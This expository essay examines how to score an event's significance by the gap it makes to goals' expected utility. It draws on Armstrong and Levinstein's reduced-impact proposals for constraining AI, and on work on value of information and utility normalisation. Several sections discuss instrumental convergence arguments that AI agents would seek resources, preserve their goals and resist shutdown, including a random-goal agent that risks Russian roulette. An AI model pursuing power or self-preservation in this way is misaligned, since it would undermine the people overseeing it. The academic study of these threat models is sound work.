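The absolute gap can't be the value of news in any decision problem, except in the trivial case of a goal that nothing affects. This is because it satisfies the triangle inequality, even though it isn't strictly a metric on beliefs, since two different beliefs can give a goal the same expected utility. An argument in one of Frankel and Kamenica's footnotes shows that when someone's beliefs move in a straight line through an intermediate belief, a measure of the value of news can satisfy the triangle inequality only if the first step has zero value. The absolute gap is positive for any step that changes the expected utility.

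### Two decisions that connect the gap to the value of information

The impossibility result concerns a single decision problem that has to work for all beliefs. For one particular prior, there is a decision whose value of information is proportional to the absolute gap. Suppose someone may buy a ticket that pays out u, a goal's utility, and the price happens to equal their prior expectation of u. They are then exactly undecided. If X is good news for the goal, they will buy after learning X and refuse after learning not-X. As the previous section showed, learning X raises the expectation by (1 − p) × gap, which is their profit, and this happens with probability p. The value of information is therefore

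p × (1 − p) × |gap|.

If X is bad news, they buy after learning not-X, and the result is the same. A ticket that pays 100 if the prize is on the left would cost 50, and learning where the prize is would be worth 1/2 × 1/2 × 100 = 25 to the buyer.

The formula works only at that price. The guest's rumour can't raise the buyer's expectation above 75, so if the ticket costs 90, hearing the rumour is worth nothing, even though it still changes the ticket's expected payout. Keeping the formula valid would mean resetting the price for each new prior, which would create a different decision problem each time.

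A second decision works for every prior. Suppose a forecaster has to announce an estimate of u, and loses the square of the error. The best estimate is always the current expected utility. Frankel and Kamenica show that under this rule, the value of a piece of news is the square of the change in the expectation. Learning X moves the estimate by (1 − p) × gap, and learning not-X moves it by −p × gap. Averaging the squares gives

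p × (1 − p)² × gap² + (1 − p) × p² × gap² = p × (1 − p) × gap².

For someone estimating u under squared loss, the value of learning whether X happened is P(X) × (1 − P(X)) × gap². Learning this is expected to reduce the variance of u by the same amount. In the doors example, the value is 1/4 × 100² = 2,500. Squared changes also pass the order-invariance test. If the guest speaks first, the expected squared change is 625 for the rumour and 1,875 for the guard's news, for a total of 2,500, the same as when the guard speaks first.

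This formula probably shows most clearly how the two ideas are related. The value of learning about an event is the squared gap, scaled by how uncertain the person was about the event. For the merchant in the harbour example, whose gap is 0.4, the value is 0.04 at a prior of 1/2 but 0.0144 at a prior of 0.9, where the merchant is less uncertain about the canal.

The two measures can therefore rank events differently. Suppose one event has a probability of 1/2 and a gap of 10, and another has a probability of 1/100 and a gap of 40. Learning whether the first happens is worth 1/4 × 100 = 25 to the forecaster, and learning whether the second happens is worth 0.0099 × 1,600, or about 16. A forecaster with time to investigate only one should choose the first. But the second would make more difference by happening, so a historian deciding which to call a turning point could reasonably choose it.

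For a single event, the goal with the largest absolute gap is also the one whose forecaster benefits most from learning about the event, because the factor p × (1 − p) is the same for every goal. If we leave out background facts, dividing that forecaster's benefit by p × (1 − p) and taking the square root gives the importance measure. Background facts complicate this because they can also change the event's probability. For example, knowing that a rival port has burned down may change how likely a canal is.

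De Lara and Gossner show that for someone undecided between several choices, the value of information that could break the tie behaves roughly like the expected distance between the old and new beliefs, as with the ticket. For someone whose best choice shifts smoothly with their beliefs, it behaves roughly like the expected squared distance, as with the forecaster. If there are only finitely many options and one is clearly best, news that moves beliefs slightly is worth nothing. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains that in this last case the first small amount of evidence can be worthless even though more of it would be valuable. The expectation gap, by contrast, gives a small event a small but non-zero score even if it would change nobody's plans.

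### Asking every decision-maker at once

The value of information depends on the decision, but one could try to remove that dependence by ranking one source of information above another only when every decision-maker agrees. The statistician David Blackwell studied this ranking in the early 1950s. As *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) states his theorem, one source is at least as valuable as another in every decision problem if and only if the second can be reproduced by adding noise to the first. For example, a messenger who reports truthfully whether the town has dug a canal is at least as useful to everyone as one who is wrong a tenth of the time, because anyone who hears the first messenger could imitate the second by reversing a tenth of the reports.

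This unanimity is appealing because it needs no choice of goals or scales, but it ranks very few events. Let the two sources be the answers to "did X happen?" and "did Y happen?", and suppose we can reproduce the second answer by adding noise to the first. We know only whether X happened, so we must report Y with the same probability in every world where X happened. The report can be correct in all those worlds only if that probability is one or zero, so Y must be true in all of them or in none. The same holds for the worlds where X did not happen. Y is therefore the same event as X, its opposite, something certain or something impossible.

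So no two genuinely different events can be ranked this way if decisions may depend on any detail of the world. Someone always has a bet on one event that learning about the other would help too little with. Even the species of Armstrong's garden plant can't rank below the name of the next president, because a person who has bet on the plant gains more from learning its species than from learning the president's name.

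Some rankings become possible if decisions depend on only a few conditions. Suppose everyone cares only about whether the town's bank will fail, and they give failure a probability of 1/2. The table shows how three pieces of information would change that probability.

| Question | Probability of failure if yes | Probability of failure if no |
|---|---|---|
| Did the auditor resign? | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Did the manager cancel a holiday? | 0.6 | 0.4 |
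| Did the bank close a branch? | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The auditor's resignation is at least as useful as the holiday in every decision, because the holiday's probabilities of failure, 0.6 and 0.4, both lie between the auditor's, 0.8 and 0.2. But Blackwell's theorem doesn't rank the auditor's resignation against the branch. News of the branch can change the decision of someone who should act only if the probability of failure is above 0.85, while news of the auditor can't. The reverse is true for someone who should act unless the probability is below 0.3.

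The gap does rank the three events, and in the same order for every goal that depends on the bank. When only two conditions matter, a goal's gap is the difference between its utilities in those conditions multiplied by the difference in probability, which is 0.6 for the auditor, 0.5 for the branch and 0.2 for the holiday. In this simple case, a ranking that holds for all such goals is easier to get than one that holds for all decision-makers.

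That advantage disappears once there are three or more conditions. Suppose one event shifts probability from decline to growth and another shifts it from collapse to boom. A goal that depends only on growth and decline has a gap only for the first event, and a goal that depends only on boom and collapse has a gap only for the second. The same event has the larger absolute gap for every goal only if one event's differences in probability are a fixed multiple of the other's. This is very unlikely for two events chosen at random. Blackwell's ranking requires the same kind of proportionality, along with further conditions. Taking the largest gap, as Armstrong and Levinstein do, makes any two events comparable, but only relative to a choice of goals and scales.

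### What makes information more valuable

Blackwell compared sources of information, but two recent papers compare decisions. They study when every possible piece of information is worth at least as much in one decision as in another. *Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2022) proves that this happens if and only if the first decision's value function is more convex than the second's, meaning that the first function minus the second is itself convex. On the V-shaped graph, a sharper bend makes information more valuable.

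Whitmeyer shows that having more options often doesn't make information more useful. In his example, a doctor examines an injured hand that may have a sprain, a simple fracture or a displaced fracture. The doctor can do nothing, which is best for a sprain, or put on a cast, which is best for a fracture. Suppose an insurer starts to cover surgery, which is worth the risk only if the doctor is confident that the bone is displaced. Information is then at least as valuable as before, whatever the doctor already believes, because the doctor has a new reason to distinguish between the two kinds of fracture. But if the insurer covers gentle exercises instead, some information loses its value. Exercises are a reasonable compromise when the doctor is unsure, so a doctor who would have been undecided between doing nothing and using a cast can now ignore weak evidence.

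The same effect appears in the door example if the contestant can also take 60 and walk away. This option raises the expected payoff without information from 50 to 60, so learning where the prize is becomes worth 40 instead of 50. Weak evidence loses a larger share of its value. A hint that moves the probability to 0.55 for one door or the other was previously worth 5, because it raised the expected payoff from 50 to 55. It is now worth nothing, because the contestant would take the 60 anyway.

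The gap is still 100 for a contestant who must keep the left door, because they can't take the offer. It falls to zero for one who can take the 60 but can't learn where the prize is, since they get 60 either way. A safe alternative can therefore also make an event less consequential, by protecting people from it even if they never learn whether it happened.

*Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (De Lara, 2026) describes exactly which changes to a decision make every piece of information at least as valuable as before. Adding an option to an existing menu does not generally guarantee this. Adding a second, independent decision does, provided its payoff is added to the original payoff. De Lara proves that adding such a decision is also the only way, in the sense that if information is always worth at least as much in a new decision as in the original, the new decision has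 the same value function as the original combined with some independent extra decision.

One direction of the proof is simple. A person who makes two independent decisions and adds up the payoffs does best by making the best choice in each. Their value function is therefore the sum of the value functions for the two decisions, and the value of any information is the sum of its values for the two decisions. Neither value can be negative, so adding the second decision never makes the information worth less.

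The value of information can be meaningfully added up over many goals. If each resident of a town has a decision to make, the total value of a piece of news to them equals its value to one person who faces all their decisions and receives the total payoff. This sum requires a common scale for the residents' payoffs. Unlike signed gaps, the values can't cancel out, because learning about the canal in time to prepare is worth at least zero to both merchants and fishermen.

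The decisions have to be separate. Suppose one contestant wants to open the door with the prize and another wants to open the empty door, each for a payoff of 100. If each has their own two doors, learning the prize's location is worth 50 to each and 100 in total. If they have to open one door together and add up their payoffs, exactly one of them gets 100 whichever door they open, so the information is worth nothing to the pair.

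Azrieli and Lehrer (2004), in *The Value of a Stochastic Information Structure*, show that a rule for scoring sources of information can represent a single decision-maker only if a source's score is an average, over its possible messages, of some number that depends on the beliefs each message produces. The sum of the value of information over many goals has this property, but the largest value doesn't. Suppose two contestants play separate games, each with two doors. A report on either game is worth 50 to the contestant in that game and nothing to the other, so the largest value is 50 for either report. Now suppose a newspaper will toss a coin to decide which report to print. A single decision-maker who would value each report at 50 must also value this newspaper at 50. But the newspaper is worth only 25 to each contestant, so the largest value is 25, while the sum is still 50.

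## Which goals to count

An event's importance score depends mostly on which goals are counted. All events get the same maximum score if the set includes every possible goal, and score close to zero if we average over goals picked at random. A useful set has to leave out most goals. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can choose which goals to keep without considering what people value.

### A family of goals defines a distance

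An expectation gap is the difference between a function's averages under two forecasts. Statisticians use the largest such gap over a family of functions as a distance between two probability distributions, usually called an *integral probability metric*. *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (2020) describes the distance this way, and *Hoeffding's Inequality for Markov Chains under Generalized Concentrability Condition* (2023) says that Alfred Müller introduced the term in 1997. If we leave out background facts, the importance measure is a distance of this kind between a forecast with X and a forecast without it.

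The choice of goals determines which distance between probability distributions the measure gives. *On Integral Probability Metrics, ϕ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) lists the families of functions, which here represent goals, that produce several well-known distances. All functions within a fixed range give the total variation distance. Functions that only record whether a quantity is below some threshold give the Kolmogorov distance, which statisticians use to test hypotheses. Functions whose values change only gradually between nearby outcomes give the Wasserstein distance.

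These distances are the same in both directions, so digging the canal and not digging it are equally consequential. The distance between two different forecasts can also be zero, as it would be for the canal if the family contained only the newspaper's goal.

Adding goals to a family does not always raise an event's score. A resident who cared equally about the merchant's goal and the port authority's would have a gap of 0.367, halfway between theirs. A mixture like this can never raise the largest gap. *Hoeffding's Inequality for Markov Chains under Generalized Concentrability Condition* restates results by Müller which imply that the largest family producing a given distance contains all such mixtures. A family with infinitely many goals can therefore give the canal the same score as the merchant's goal alone.

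### Every event ties if every goal counts

If the family contains every goal on a scale from 0 to 1, the importance measure is the total variation distance. *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games* (2021) notes this for functions whose highest and lowest values differ by at most 1. Sriperumbudur and colleagues allow values from −1 to 1, which doubles the distance. For goals that depend only on the harbour's trade, the distance is 0.4, the same as the merchant's figure.

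But goals can depend on more than trade. One possible goal is that the canal exists. Its utility is 1 in every world with the canal and 0 in every other world, so its gap is 1, the largest possible. We can construct a similar goal for any event, so the species of Armstrong's garden plant, the twitch of a thumb and a world war would all score 1. Background facts couldn't separate their scores either, because none could go higher.

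Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that if the family contains all functions, with no limit on their scale, the distance between any two different distributions is infinite. Multiplying a goal's utilities by a million also multiplies its gap by a million, so the gaps have no upper bound.

The tie arises because X and not-X have no world in common. Armstrong and Levinstein ran into the same problem when they considered comparing the two forecasts directly, without using goals. The standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is infinite for every event, because X is certain in one forecast and impossible in the other. Sriperumbudur and colleagues point out that a broad class of such measures gives the same value to every pair of distributions that don't overlap, whereas an integral probability metric can give different pairs different values. A family of goals can therefore break the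 tie, but only if it leaves some goals out.

Sriperumbudur and colleagues also connect these distances to telling two distributions apart, which helps explain the tie. Suppose a visitor has to guess whether the town dug its canal, with even odds at the start, and can see only how trade is doing. The best rule is to guess that it did if trade is growing or booming, which is right 70 per cent of the time. In general, the best possible success rate is (1 + total variation distance)/2, which here is (1 + 0.4)/2. A visitor who can look anywhere will look for the canal itself and always be right, which corresponds to a distance of 1. So if every goal counts, the score shows only that someone with complete information could tell whether X happened, which is true of every event.

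### Random goals make every event look trivial

Averaging the gaps avoids the tie, because very few goals depend only on whether the canal exists. But to average over all goals, we need a way of drawing them at random. Suppose we draw the utility of each outcome independently, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If dᵢ is the difference that X makes to the probability of outcome i, the gap is the sum of each dᵢ multiplied by a random utility. Positive and negative gaps are equally likely and average out to zero, so we need the standard deviation to see how large they typically are. Each random utility has a variance of 1/12, and multiplying it by dᵢ multiplies its variance by dᵢ². The variances of independent terms add up, so

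standard deviation of the gap = √(1/12 × Σ dᵢ²).

The average size of the gap, ignoring sign, can't be larger than this.

For the harbour, the squared differences are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, which add up to 0.2. The standard deviation is √(0.2/12), or about 0.129. Suppose we describe the harbour in more detail by splitting each condition of trade into 1,000 equally probable varieties. Each difference becomes a thousand times smaller and its square a million times smaller, but there are only a thousand times as many squares to add. Their sum falls to 0.0002 and the standard deviation to 0.004, even though nothing about the canal or the surveyor's forecast has changed. Complete worlds differ in far more than a thousand ways, so the average gap is practically zero for any event that leaves the details of the future uncertain.

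Taking the largest gap from a random sample doesn't help much, because even among a million random goals it would be about five standard deviations, or 0.02. The merchant's gap stays at 0.4 however finely we divide the outcomes, because the merchant's goal assigns the same utility to all 1,000 varieties of boom. Independent draws almost never produce a goal like that.

The level of detail can change how events rank as well as how large the numbers are, so using the numbers only for ranking does not avoid the problem. Suppose a lighthouse would move a probability of 0.3 from growth to boom, and a sea wall would move 0.2 from collapse to decline. With four undivided conditions, the standard deviations are 0.122 for the lighthouse and 0.082 for the sea wall. A busy harbour can vary in more ways than a failing one, so we might split boom and growth into 1,000 varieties each and leave the other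 two whole. The lighthouse's standard deviation then falls to 0.004, below the sea wall's, which stays at 0.082.

No complete world is possible both with and without X, so Σ dᵢ² is the sum of the squared probabilities given X plus the same sum given not-X. Each sum is larger if the forecast concentrates on fewer worlds. The typical gap therefore depends on how predictable the future is in each case, not on how the two futures differ. A famine and a change in the colour of the town's flag would get the same score if they left the future equally predictable.

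Armstrong and Levinstein suggested that a bounded *Bregman divergence*, another way to compare distributions, might work where the Kullback–Leibler divergence fails, but they left the question open. The simplest one is the sum of squared differences in probability. The same sum appears in the formula for random goals, so it also shrinks towards zero as the outcomes become more detailed.

### Leaving out goals that depend on the event

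Armstrong and Levinstein write in a footnote that the family of goals must exclude utility functions that "care directly about whether X". This removes the goal that the canal exists, but it leaves goals that depend on traces of the canal. Suppose a clerk records the town's public works in a ledger and makes a mistake one time in a hundred. The ledger then lists a canal with probability 0.99 if the town digs one and 0.01 if it doesn't, so the goal of having that entry in the ledger has a gap of 0.98. Goals about the heap of excavated mud or a child's drawing of a barge could have gaps almost as large. The garden plant also leaves traces, such as a photograph, so excluding only goals about X itself would still leave the canal and the plant nearly tied, just below 1 instead of at 1.

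Traces are harder to exclude, because a trace is just an effect that reveals its cause. Armstrong and Levinstein discuss a similar problem for another of their definitions, which describes worlds using a huge number of variables. The variables can't include the AI's own electricity consumption, which shows directly whether the AI is on, but they can include the entire county's consumption if the AI's share is likely to disappear in the noise. A similar rule for goals would keep those about large totals and drop those about small details. This would exclude goals about the ledger, but also the goal that one particular child survives.

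A rule based only on how strongly a fact depends on X cannot separate mere traces from the consequences that matter. For example, the ledger entry depends on the canal much more strongly than a trade boom does, but the boom is more important.

Another option is to count traces instead of excluding them. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if someone lived in nineteenth-century London and no record of them remains, they probably had very little impact. To turn this into a scale, they imagine an ideal observer who receives a random sample of the facts about the world perhaps fifty years after the event. The event's impact is greater if the observer needs a smaller sample to favour one answer about whether it happened by more than ten to one. If the canal's only trace were a ledger entry, the observer would probably need a huge sample to find it, but if the canal had transformed the region, there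 would be evidence almost everywhere. This approach needs no family of goals, but it measures how widespread an event's effects are, not how much they matter. If every office in a country switched from black ink to blue, even a small sample could reveal the change, although it would matter little.

### Whether human values have to enter the choice

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest choosing the family of goals by having an AI select utility functions that probably include everything people value or might value. They would then add various other goals in case the first set has weaknesses nobody has thought of.

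The goals people might have include nearly everything, since anyone could bet money on the species of a garden plant. The measure uses the largest gap, so one person with such a bet is enough to make the plant look important. Adding possible goals can raise the largest gap but never lower it, which makes it more likely that something trivial gets a high score. An average over the goals people actually have would avoid this. It also wouldn't vanish like the average over random goals, because millions of people share an interest in things like wages and health. But it would give a very low score to an event that destroyed a village of 200 people if the rest of the world didn't care about them.

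Armstrong later argued that a purely formal rule can't choose the family of goals. He imagined an AI whose output might turn on a yellow light or start a nuclear war. A goal could assign a utility of 100 if the light stays off for the next hour and an astronomically negative utility if it comes on. Under this goal, turning on the light is a catastrophe, while starting the war has little impact. Rescaling the utilities to run from 0 to 1 doesn't help, because turning on the light still lowers the utility by 1.

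Armstrong accepts that this is a stupid goal, but he thinks ruling it out requires a definition of a reasonable goal that captures something of human values. Physical facts alone are not enough. Every action is irreversible in some way, so a rule against irreversible changes can't explain why a broken vase matters more than a disturbed air current.

He also thinks this is easier than specifying human values in full. People who disagree deeply about morality can still agree that an AI shouldn't smash vases needlessly and that air currents are unimportant. Such agreement is encouraging for a measure of significance, but it may not extend to harder cases, such as the extinction of a beetle nobody has studied.

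Another researcher was less worried by Armstrong's argument, pointing out that people often make progress on problems that are unsolvable in full generality, including in the design of programming languages. An AI system that described the world in sensible terms might never treat the yellow-light goal as reasonable. This is a fair point about practice, but we still have to define "sensible", and that is the main thing we want from a definition of significance.

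Turner disagreed with Armstrong more directly, arguing that an extremely broad set of goals is enough, including very simple ones such as staying switched on or seeing as many blue pixels as possible. This relies on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that things such as survival and resources are useful for almost any goal. For example, a nuclear war would make the blue-pixel goal much harder to pursue, while a yellow light normally wouldn't.

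However, Turner's argument is about attainable utility, which is the expected utility an agent could reach if it pursued a goal. The expectation gap concerns how well the goal will actually fare. If nobody is trying to produce blue pixels, a war might hardly change their number. Turner's reply may therefore work for a measure based on attainable utility but not for Armstrong and Levinstein's.

One critic doubted that random goals would work even for Turner's measure, expecting most of the variation in their utility to come from irrelevant details, such as the positions of air molecules. The expectation gap's formula for random goals supports this worry. If we draw each world's utility independently, two worlds that differ only in the position of one molecule are as likely to have very different utilities as two that differ by a war.

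Turner answered that the proposed goals depend on what an agent observes, not on the state of the world. If the agent's camera can't detect individual molecules, their positions can't directly affect how well the agent achieves such a goal. But the critic had pointed out that some things that matter to people are also hard to observe, such as a poisonous gas in the room. The choice of sensor also determines which events look important, since a camera on the quay would mostly record ships and one in the estuary would mostly record herons.

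Favouring simple goals is another way to remove most goals about molecules, because specifying where all the molecules are takes a very long description. It would not remove the yellow-light goal or the goal that the canal exists, since a short sentence describes either one.

The critic didn't think that a measure had to be neutral about values, only that choosing the goals should be easier than teaching an AI everything that people value. One could include a broad sample of things people care about, or try to infer what they care about from the state in which they have left the world. This is close to Armstrong's position, and it seems the most promising for a measure of significance. It gives up on finding a family of goals that doesn't depend on anyone's values, but it still avoids weighing those values against each other.

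### How the way of sampling goals affects the conclusions

Philosophers have studied random goals to test instrumental convergence, the idea Nick Bostrom used to argue that a superintelligent AI would probably seek resources and protect itself, whatever its final goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow examines what follows if we know nothing about the AI's goal and treat it as a random draw. He assumes that every world has the same expected utility, that a world's utility is equally likely to be above or below this average by any given amount, and that knowing one world's utility does not help predict another's.

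Under these assumptions, Gallow proves that a random goal is as likely to favour one act over another as the reverse. He writes the difference between the two expected utilities as a sum of differences in probability, each multiplied by a random utility. The formula for the gap has the same form, so for any event, including a nuclear war, a random goal is as likely to have a positive gap as a negative one.

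Gallow shows that with three or more options, if the random utilities follow a bell curve, an act that leaves less to chance is more likely to be the best. In one of his examples, three acts have probabilities of 38, 33 and 29 per cent of being the best. The expected utility of a predictable act varies more from goal to goal, because a goal might rate its likely outcome very high or very low. The act is therefore also more likely to be the worst. The average gap over random goals increases with predictability for the same reason.

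Gallow finds two other biases. An agent with random goals tends to keep its goals as they are, at least in many simple decisions, and tends to choose acts that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent can take the first of five prizes or wait and choose one of the others. A random goal ranks the first prize highest only one time in five, so the agent will usually wait.

An option that leaves more choices later can still be dangerous, though. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. More of its possible plans begin with a round of roulette than with the safe option, so under his assumptions it will probably play.

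The results also depend on whether goals can concern the act itself. Suppose an agent can bring about any outcome for certain, or choose an act that leaves the outcome to chance. The uncertain act can never be better than all the others if the agent's goal depends only on the outcome, but an agent that also cares how the outcome came about may prefer the uncertain act because it wants to be surprised. Gallow thinks models that allow such goals are more realistic. For example, an AI that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its work to take over the world. Armstrong and Levinstein have to rule out some goals of this kind, because a goal that depends directly on X gives every event the maximum score.

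Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but only weakly supports Bostrom's fears, and that we need empirical work on what goals AI systems are likely to have. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler dispute one of the biases Gallow accepts, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of the original idea with weaker assumptions about how to sample goals. His main condition is symmetry: swapping the utilities of any two outcomes gives an equally likely goal. He also requires that the sampling exclude no kind of goal except complete indifference. Under these assumptions, if one option offers every possibility that another does and more, an agent is more likely to choose it. But most real choices open some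 possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that symmetry doesn't always determine which of these options an agent is more likely to choose.

We can adapt his proof to the harbour's four conditions of trade. Suppose an agent can have either a veto or a boost. A veto lets it rule out one condition, leaving the other three equally likely. A boost lets it raise the probability of one condition to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent happy with every condition but one gets an expected utility of 1 from the veto and 5/6 from the boost. An agent happy with only one condition gets 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from the boost. Easily pleased agents therefore prefer the veto and demanding agents prefer the boost, even though neither way of sampling favours any condition over the others.

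The same problem affects rankings of events. Suppose a shipyard would move a probability of 0.3 from decline in trade to growth, while a treaty would raise the probabilities of boom and growth by 0.2 each and lower those of decline and collapse by 0.2 each. One family contains the four goals that succeed in exactly one condition of trade, and another contains the six that succeed in either of two conditions. Every goal has a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

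| Goals in the family | Shipyard, largest gap | Treaty, largest gap | Shipyard, average gap | Treaty, average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One condition succeeds | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| Two conditions succeed | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.133 |

If we use the largest gap, the shipyard is more consequential for the first family and the treaty for the second. Using the average absolute gap reverses both rankings. Both families treat the four conditions exactly alike, so being neutral between outcomes isn't enough to determine which event matters more.

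Tarsney concludes that predicting an agent's choice can require substantive information about where its goals come from. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) extends Gallow's argument toward the same conclusion and adds that some predictions about AI systems may depend on technical assumptions about how they work. For a measure of significance, the corresponding information is what the people affected by an event want. For example, if the townspeople mostly want to avoid decline and collapse, that is a reason to use goals that succeed in both of the other conditions. The treaty then matters more than the shipyard when measured by the largest gap.

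## Putting goals on one scale and comparing events

The canal scored 0.4 because the merchant's gap was larger than the port authority's 0.333. If the port authority scored the four conditions of trade 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, it would still make all the same choices, but its gap would triple to 1 and replace the merchant's as the largest. We therefore have to put different goals on a common scale before comparing their gaps.

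### Range or standard deviation

The simplest method divides each gap by the goal's range, the difference between its highest and lowest possible utilities. Another divides by the standard deviation of the goal's utility, which measures how much the utility typically differs from its average. These methods can rank two events in opposite orders.

Suppose a new tariff would raise a merchant's expected lifetime wealth by 30,000. That wealth could be anywhere from 0 to 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of 300,000. Suppose also that a storm tonight has an even chance of happening and would lower a sailor's chance of getting home safely from 1.00 to 0.98. The sailor's goal has a utility of 1 for getting home safely and 0 otherwise. The overall chance of getting home safely is 0.99, so the standard deviation of the utility is √(0.99 × 0.01), or about 0.0995.

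| Event | Size of gap | Gap divided by range | Gap divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff | 30,000 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Storm | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The tariff is more consequential when goals are scaled by their range. Scaling by standard deviation puts the storm ahead, because the sailor almost always gets home and a change of 0.02 is large compared with how much the sailor's safety normally varies.

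Scaling by standard deviation relates the gap to the share of the uncertainty about a goal that the news removes. Learning whether X happened reduces the forecaster's variance for the goal's utility by p × (1 − p) × gap² on average. Dividing this by the variance before the news gives the share removed, which is about 1 per cent for the storm and, if the tariff also has a probability of 1/2, a quarter of 1 per cent for the tariff.

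The disadvantage is that the score now depends on how probable the event was. If the chance of a storm were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 2, its score would rise from 0.20 to 1.41, although the storm would be just as dangerous. If the family included every possible goal, the score would depend only on the event's probability. Learning whether X happened can't remove more than all of the uncertainty about a goal, so no scaled gap can exceed 1/√(p × (1 − p)), and the goal that X happens reaches this limit. Any event with a 1 in 2 chance would therefore score 2, and any one-in-a-million event would score 1,000. We could avoid this by calculating the standard deviation from a reference forecast that doesn't change with p.

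Philosophers face a similar choice when they compare ethical theories. Someone who is unsure which theory is right might average the values the theories give to each act, weighting each theory by how probable it seems. But each theory has its own arbitrary unit. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue that equally probable theories should have "equal say" in the decision, and that scaling each theory's values by their standard deviation achieves this best.

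In their main example against using the range, a murderer is at Sophie's door, and she could save her family by lying. She gives a 1 per cent probability to a theory that absolutely forbids lying, and 99 per cent to a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. If we scale both theories to the same range, the lie is as bad on the first theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the second. Sophie should then not lie, even if she gives the first theory a probability of only 0.000001 per cent.

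The strict theory has so much influence because almost all acts fall at one end of its scale or the other. If half are at each end, the standard deviation is half the range. If another theory has 98 per cent of acts in the middle and 1 per cent at each end, its standard deviation is only 7 per cent of its range. Scaling by standard deviation instead of range therefore increases the second theory's influence relative to the strict theory about sevenfold.

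Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give a geometric argument. A theory that assigns every option the same value has no influence on a decision, so they measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest theory of that kind. If each theory is a point whose coordinates are the values it assigns to the options, the straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation of those values. Other definitions of distance lead to other scales. Adding up the differences along each coordinate gives the average distance from the median, and taking the largest difference gives the range again. They accept that the straight-line distance isn't obviously the right one, but a separate argument based on voting power also leads them to the standard deviation.

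Armstrong, who worked on this problem with them, was less convinced. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he argues that the range has the best formal properties. Adding a duplicate of an existing option can change the standard deviation but never the range. Irrelevant information can also change the standard deviation. Suppose an agent has two choices, worth 0 and 1, so the variance is 1/4. If it will first see whether a document is in black or blue ink, with equal probability, and can choose differently in each case, it has four possible plans. Their expected utilities are 0, 1/2, 1/2 and 1, so the variance falls to 1/8, while the range is still 1.

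These objections don't affect the storm's score. They concern the spread of utility over an agent's options, while the sailor's standard deviation is over outcomes weighted by probability. Splitting an outcome into a black-ink version and a blue-ink version splits its probability too, so the standard deviation stays the same.

A third scale, which Armstrong found the most intuitive, is the difference between the results of a goal's best plan and a random plan. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* points out that an agent completely ignorant of its own goal would give up this much utility to discover it, so the scale is a kind of value of information. But Armstrong later wrote in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* that "random plan" isn't well defined.

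Whichever scale we choose, we should set it once for each goal, not again for each event. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject methods that rescale theories for every decision, because these methods would make every decision equally high-stakes for every theory. If we rescaled the merchant's goal by the best and worst results each event could lead to, losing a coin could score as high as losing a ship.

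No statistical scale can measure how much is at stake, though. Suppose someone's only goal is to have tea instead of coffee this morning. A broken kettle takes this goal from 1 to 0, so on the range scale it is more consequential than the canal. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say reflects anything about how theories actually compare, or is only a reasonable way to reach a decision. A fair procedure may be enough to make a decision, but a definition of significance seems to need more.

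### Goals with no upper limit

A goal that counts all the happy people who will ever live has no maximum, so its range is infinite, and dividing any finite gap by that range gives zero. Without scaling, such a goal can dominate all the others. Armstrong's example is "exponential utilitarianism", which multiplies average utility by 2 to the power of the population. In a choice about creating ten thousand people, it outweighs more ordinary theories even if it is almost certainly false. A family of goals that included it unscaled would rank events almost entirely by their effect on population.

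Some unbounded goals have a finite standard deviation, but others don't. Suppose a goal has a utility of 1.5 with probability 1/2, 1.5² with probability 1/4, 1.5³ with probability 1/8, and so on. Its expected utility is 3 but its variance is infinite, so dividing by the standard deviation again turns every finite gap into zero. The average distance from the median works better here because it is finite whenever the expected utility is. In this example it is 1.5, so a gap of 0.3 would score 0.2. However, this scale exaggerates rare risks even more than the standard deviation does, and would give the storm a score of 2.

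We could also cap the goal. Armstrong and Levinstein require a cap on the task they give their AI, so that it can't accept a large impact in exchange for an even larger gain. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, for example, the AI's goal counts paperclips only up to a thousand. Caps are less suitable for the goals that measure significance. With a low cap, changes above the cap don't count, and a high cap makes ordinary gaps tiny. If a goal counts living people up to ten billion, a famine that kills a million people has a scaled gap of 0.0001, while the kettle still scores 1.

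A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested a different unit, making one dollar worth the same to every theory. This works for unbounded goals, because it depends only on how much a little more money would help. Applied to events, it would measure a gap by the money needed to make up for it, which favours the rich. Suppose one person has 10,000 dollars and another has a million, each person's utility is the logarithm of their wealth, and an event would make each lose 1 per cent of it. Their gaps are equal in utility, but in dollars they are about 100 and 10,000. Dollars also give strange results for goals that money can hardly advance, since even a tiny gap would then be worth a very large sum. A partial remedy that came out of the discussion was to replace the dollar with a small share of everything a person owns.

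### Turning many gaps into one score

Armstrong and Levinstein use the largest gap, but mention a "softer" maximum as an alternative for one of their other definitions of impact. A *soft maximum* is an average that gives extra weight to larger values. One common version is

(1/β) × ln(average of e^(β × |gap|)).

When β is close to zero, this is almost the ordinary average, and as β grows it approaches the largest gap. Another option is a *quantile*, such as the 90th percentile, which is the gap that 90 per cent of the goals don't exceed.

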